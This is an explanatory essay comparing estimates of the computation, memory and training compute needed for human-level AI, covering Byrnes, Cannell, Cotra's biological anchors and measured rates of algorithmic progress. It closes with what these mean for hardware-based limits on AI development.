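Cannell estimates that running a brain-sized network would take about 1,000 graphics chips. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that one chip from 2021 has enough computing power to run the network at the brain's slow speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory it needs. At one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses take up 100 terabytes, which would fill 1,250 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Once the network is loaded, those chips could run about 1,000 copies of it at the same time. Cannell and Byrnes therefore both expect to need roughly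 one chip per mind, but they disagree about whether a single mind could run on one chip alone.

Cannell also thinks Byrnes underestimates the computation. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying dense tables of numbers, in which every input connects to every output. Connections in the cortex are at least ten times sparser, so the chip would have to fill the gaps with zeros. Including those zeros, there are 10<sup>15</sup> connections, and updating them 100 times a second takes 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Another reader of Byrnes's essay got a similar result by assuming 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times a second.

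The Metaculus median of 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s came from 108 forecasters predicting how much compute a system would need five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes found only one specific argument for such a high figure in the Metaculus discussion. He suspects many forecasters noticed that the AI of the time fell short of human ability and assumed the solution was more compute, not better algorithms.

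| Estimate | Computation (FLOP/s) | Memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | up to 10<sup>14</sup> | 10 gigabytes, later up to 100 | One gaming PC |
| Cannell | 10<sup>17</sup> on dense hardware | 100 terabytes | About 1,000 chips, shared by 1,000 copies |
| Reader of Byrnes's essay | 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 68 terabytes | 17 H100 chips for the computation, 850 for the memory |
| Metaculus median, 2023 | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | No estimate | 3,600 RTX 4090 cards at full speed |

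Byrnes's and Cannell's memory estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 because Byrnes counts what a person knows, while Cannell counts the brain's connections. Cannell also expects a more compact network to need much more computation, but Byrnes doesn't.

An AI that keeps learning while it works may also need memory for unlikely hypotheses. Byrnes guesses that keeping track of them matters for less than 1 per cent of the brain's signals, so slower storage could handle them. But he lists this among his main doubts, and accepts that an AI might need 10 to 100 terabytes after all.

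Today's language models are also limited more by memory than by arithmetic. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs only 0.5 per cent of an RTX 4090's computing power to write at speaking pace. But if it has a trillion parameters in total, storing them at 8 bits each takes 1,000 gigabytes, the memory of 42 cards. Much of that space holds facts that an ordinary person doesn't know, so a human-level system might need less memory. Karpathy's proposed core of 2 billion parameters would easily fit on one card, though it is uncertain whether developers can make such a small model reason well enough.

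### A lifetime of computation

The computation a brain uses to learn is its computing rate times the time it spends learning. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a brain performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell gives 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for 30 years. Carlsmith's full range of rates would give 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

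Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4, about the largest published estimate for any model as of 2025. That is 500 times the central estimate for the brain and five times the highest. So the brain seems to learn using less compute, which counts against the idea that AI could need less compute because brains are inefficient.

The result is different if one counts only facts. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It can hold at most 470 billion bits of factual knowledge, so each bit took at least 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP. If a person learns Landauer's billion bits in a lifetime of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, each bit takes 100 times as much. With Byrnes's original ceiling of 100 billion bits, the person and the model use about the same amount per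 bit. The brain's advantage is therefore that it also learns other things with the same computation, including how to move, see and deal with unfamiliar problems.

If a lifetime of brain computation were enough with existing methods, human-level AI should have arrived by about 2022. Google trained its PaLM model that year with roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but PaLM was clearly not a substitute for a person. Cannell predicted in 2023 that AGI would take about as much training compute as GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. GPT-4 fell short, but that much compute could still be enough with better methods.

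Cannell thinks memory helps explain why models trained with a brain's worth of FLOP still lacked some human abilities. By his estimate, the brain uses about one byte of memory for every FLOP, while a graphics chip performs hundreds or thousands of operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Two learners can therefore perform the same number of operations while one uses its memory far more. But nobody has shown that this accounts for the difference in ability.

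### Training compared with running

Training takes far more compute relative to running for language models than for people. Byrnes points out that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as much as the model would use writing at speaking pace, day and night, for about 850,000 years. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, suggested that training a future AI could take several hundred million times as much compute as running one copy for a year.

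A high ratio means whoever trains the first human-level system can immediately run a huge number of copies. If a company trained the model above in 100 days, the same chips would have enough computing power for about 3 million copies writing at speaking pace. With the brain's ratio of 20, fitting 20 years of learning into 100 days would take about 73 times the hardware that one copy needs, so the company could run only about 73 copies. But far more people could afford to train such a system.

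The number of useful connections in the brain could matter even more for training an AI than for running it. Under the Chinchilla rule, a network with ten times as many parameters takes 100 times as much computation to train. A network with 100 trillion parameters, one per synapse, would take about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, or 2,400 times as much as Grok 4. If the brain is equivalent to only a trillion parameters, as in Byrnes's guess about groups of synapses, the total falls to about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a scale companies could already reach in 2025. This is the strongest effect inefficient storage could have on the compute AI needs, but it applies only to an AI that learns like a transformer.

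### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used quantities from biology to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would make the training affordable.

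Cotra called her estimates anchors. The lifetime anchor is the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that a brain performs through childhood and into adulthood. The evolution anchor, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, covers the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. Three others start from a network that performs about as much computation per second as a brain, or somewhat more, and use scaling laws to estimate how much data it needs. They differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance, from about a second to years. The genome anchor uses a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

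The anchors' estimates differ so much that the forecast depends heavily on how they are weighted. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor 5 per cent, the evolution and genome anchors 10 per cent each, and the three brain-sized networks 65 per cent together. She left the last 10 per cent for the possibility that none of them would be enough. Her median date was around 2050.

Yudkowsky argued in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that this kind of forecast never works. He doubted that brains and computers are similar enough to compare. He also argued that the compute AI needs depends on what developers know, and that nobody can calculate it for a method that hasn't been invented. His example was Moravec, who used his 1988 estimate of the brain's computation to predict human-level AI by about 2010.

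Karnofsky replied that the anchors were more useful for setting rough limits than for predicting a particular date. This is a reasonable defence, but the limits are very loose. PaLM passed the lifetime anchor without becoming transformative, which supports Yudkowsky's doubts about using it as a target. But language models became much more capable as developers used more compute, so Cotra was right to treat compute as a major constraint.

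Another weakness of her forecast was its assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given ability roughly every two and a half years, which would reduce it by a factor of 16 in a decade. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the factor would be about 59,000. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports the blogger Scott Alexander's view that underestimating this progress may have made her forecast more than a decade too late. Cotra has since moved her estimate to the 2030s.

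### How fast the compute for a fixed ability falls

The best-known estimate of this progress comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It found that the compute needed to train a language model to predict text equally well fell by about two-thirds each year between 2012 and 2023. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, quotes the researchers as saying their method doesn't cover tasks such as coding and mathematics.

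Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to include such tasks. Tests of AI go out of date quickly, because early models score almost nothing on a hard test and later ones score almost full marks on an easy one. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α determines how steeply scores rise with ability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. On this scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The best models have improved by about 0.55 a year.

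Ho and colleagues combined these abilities with estimates of training compute and found that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 2 to 50 times across families of models. Two other ways of analysing the data gave central estimates of 10 and 20 times.

The highest of the main estimates comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, to see how fast the compute required was falling. It fell 16-fold a year by the median line, and about 60-fold by an average that gave some levels more weight.

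These figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an ability that another developer has already reached. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, produced most of the result. Their developers are widely believed to have made up for weaker algorithms by using a lot of compute, which makes later models look like huge improvements. For example, Meta's final training run for Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.79 million chip-hours on less powerful chips.

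Scher replied that the requirement also fell 16- to 26-fold a year at levels of ability that neither model affected. His own guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 200. After reviewing all these estimates, Epoch AI settled on about 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50. Small differences in the annual rate become enormous within a few years:

| Estimate | Fall in one year | Fall in five years |
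|---|---|---|
| Study led by Ho, 2024 | 3-fold | 240-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 7,800-fold |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 100,000-fold |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1 million-fold |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 780 million-fold |

### Where the gains come from

The higher figures are hard to believe if they describe only better algorithms. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If algorithms had become 10 times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, although the two networks have broadly similar designs.

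Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements by replacing parts of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a 10-fold gain at this scale, while the 2024 study implies a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

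Much of the difference seems to come from improvements that save more compute as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that most language programs used before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the scale of 2023 models, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule contributed another factor of 3.7.

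Some of the measured progress may therefore come from using the same invention at a larger scale. But the experiments used less than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the researchers had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of 2023. They also didn't test better training data, which may be just as important.

Distillation and text written by stronger models can also greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the original BERT's abilities and took only 3 per cent as much compute to train. Such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model, so they are a fair measure of the compute needed to copy an ability but understate the compute needed to reach it for the first time.

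### What small models show

Small models provide some of the clearest evidence that early AI was inefficient. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that efficiency improved two- to fivefold each year.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes discusses Karpathy's program nanochat, which trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. Without the hardware factor, the gain is 100-fold, or a little less than twofold a year.

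Byrnes concludes that developers usually get close to the most efficient version of a method fairly quickly. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have added up to less than a 10-fold gain since 2018. Many other improvements have natural limits, because a chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time and rounding can't shrink a parameter below one bit. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* replied that Byrnes was leaving out large gains from training models to reason and follow instructions. With such training, a small model can match a much larger one that lacks it.

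People could therefore have trained a model like GPT-3 with far less compute than OpenAI used. We don't know how much further the requirement can fall. For factual knowledge, the limit of about 2 bits per parameter leaves little room for further savings, and small models have hardly become more knowledgeable since 2023. For reasoning, there is no known minimum. These trends don't show that the brain is wasteful, because they only compare newer AI with older AI.

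### The first system and later ones

The estimates for running human-level AI describe mature systems. Byrnes's estimate is for three years after the method is widely known, and Metaculus's is for five years after the first demonstration. The first system could need much more compute, because its developers won't yet know which parts are necessary. For example, researchers had used attention for several years before "Attention Is All You Need" showed in 2017 that a model could work without many of the parts around it.

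Suppose the first human-level system took 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train. If the training compute needed to match it then fell 60-fold a year, it would reach the brain's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a little over two years. At 10-fold a year that would take four years, and at threefold more than eight. These times assume that the trend continues and that a human-level system can be trained with so little compute. They may also depend on the first system already existing, since later developers could use it to help train theirs.

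Byrnes thinks the first system may not run on one of the world's largest computers. Researchers try out many more ideas on small machines, so a university or a start-up might find a better method and develop it with the hardware it has. It may also be hard to say which system was first. Using a model described on Astral Codex Ten, the researcher Tom Davidson predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

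### A different kind of AI or more scaling

Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects a new kind of AI, with learning methods like the brain's, to need about one gaming graphics card for both training and running. He argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating people's writing and will never be able to build a billion-dollar company without help. Because people can do such things with brains that grow from a small genome, he infers that there is a fairly simple learning method nobody has discovered yet.

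He thinks training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. If he means models like PaLM, that is about 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or almost a year of one RTX 4090 running at full speed. Finishing in a couple of weeks, as he expects, would take about 25 cards. A brain running at his ceiling of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s would perform 40 times as much computation in 32 years as this training run. His claim therefore holds only if the new method needs much less computation than a brain running at that ceiling, and his earlier guess of a hundredfold saving would allow this.

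The brain shows that a learner can become a capable adult with far less data than a language model uses, and probably with less computation. So the best argument that AI could need very little compute rests on how efficiently the brain learns, and it holds even if the brain's storage isn't wasteful. But we can't infer from the brain whether its method would run well on ordinary chips or when anyone will find it. Byrnes guesses that someone will find it in 5 to 25 years. He admits that very profitable technologies rarely stay undiscovered for long after they become possible, but he gives examples of some that did, including the suitcase with wheels.

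The case for continued scaling relies on a measurable trend. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, and predicts growth of about 3.5-fold a year in future. The abilities of the best models have risen steadily over the same period on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. Progress since Byrnes's essay hasn't revealed the ceiling he predicts, though a steady trend can't prove there isn't one.

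If human-level AI comes from scaling, it will need a great deal of compute at first. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that developers who can afford to train large models gain the most from better algorithms. A home user running the same algorithms on one graphics card would probably gain much less.

### Limits on hardware

Governments could try to control dangerous AI by monitoring large groups of chips and banning training runs above a certain size. This could work for a while if the first human-level systems need huge data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that algorithmic progress would force governments to keep lowering the threshold, and could eventually let developers use groups of chips too small for anyone to monitor. The rule would become impractical if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

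The rate of progress determines how long this takes. If a dangerous model needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today and the requirement falls 10-fold a year, it will need 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in four years. About 100 RTX 4090 cards could do that much computation in two weeks. If the requirement fell threefold a year instead, it would take more than eight years to reach 10<sup>22</sup>.

A limit on compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that would make the limit less effective. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that attempts to slow algorithmic progress will probably fail if compute keeps growing, because existing algorithms save more at larger scales. By the same reasoning, freezing compute should remove part of the yearly efficiency gain. AI systems that do AI research could make up for this by finding better algorithms on existing chips. Forethought's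 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that if these systems could keep speeding up their own progress this way, hardware limits wouldn't prevent a very rapid increase in ability. Epoch AI considers this possible but thinks a shortage of training compute would probably slow it.

If Byrnes is right about a new kind of AI, limits on data centres would achieve little. He expects tens of thousands of people or groups worldwide could train a superintelligent system once the method is known. Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 RTX 4090 cards by the time of his 2023 essay, mostly to individuals.

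The limits could fail even if training still took a lot of compute, as long as running a trained system took little. Byrnes expects that someone would eventually leak a trained system's parameters, and that others could then adapt it with far less compute than the original training took. Whether they could run it at home would again depend on memory. A 100-gigabyte system would need only a few gaming cards, while a 100-terabyte system would need more than 4,000.
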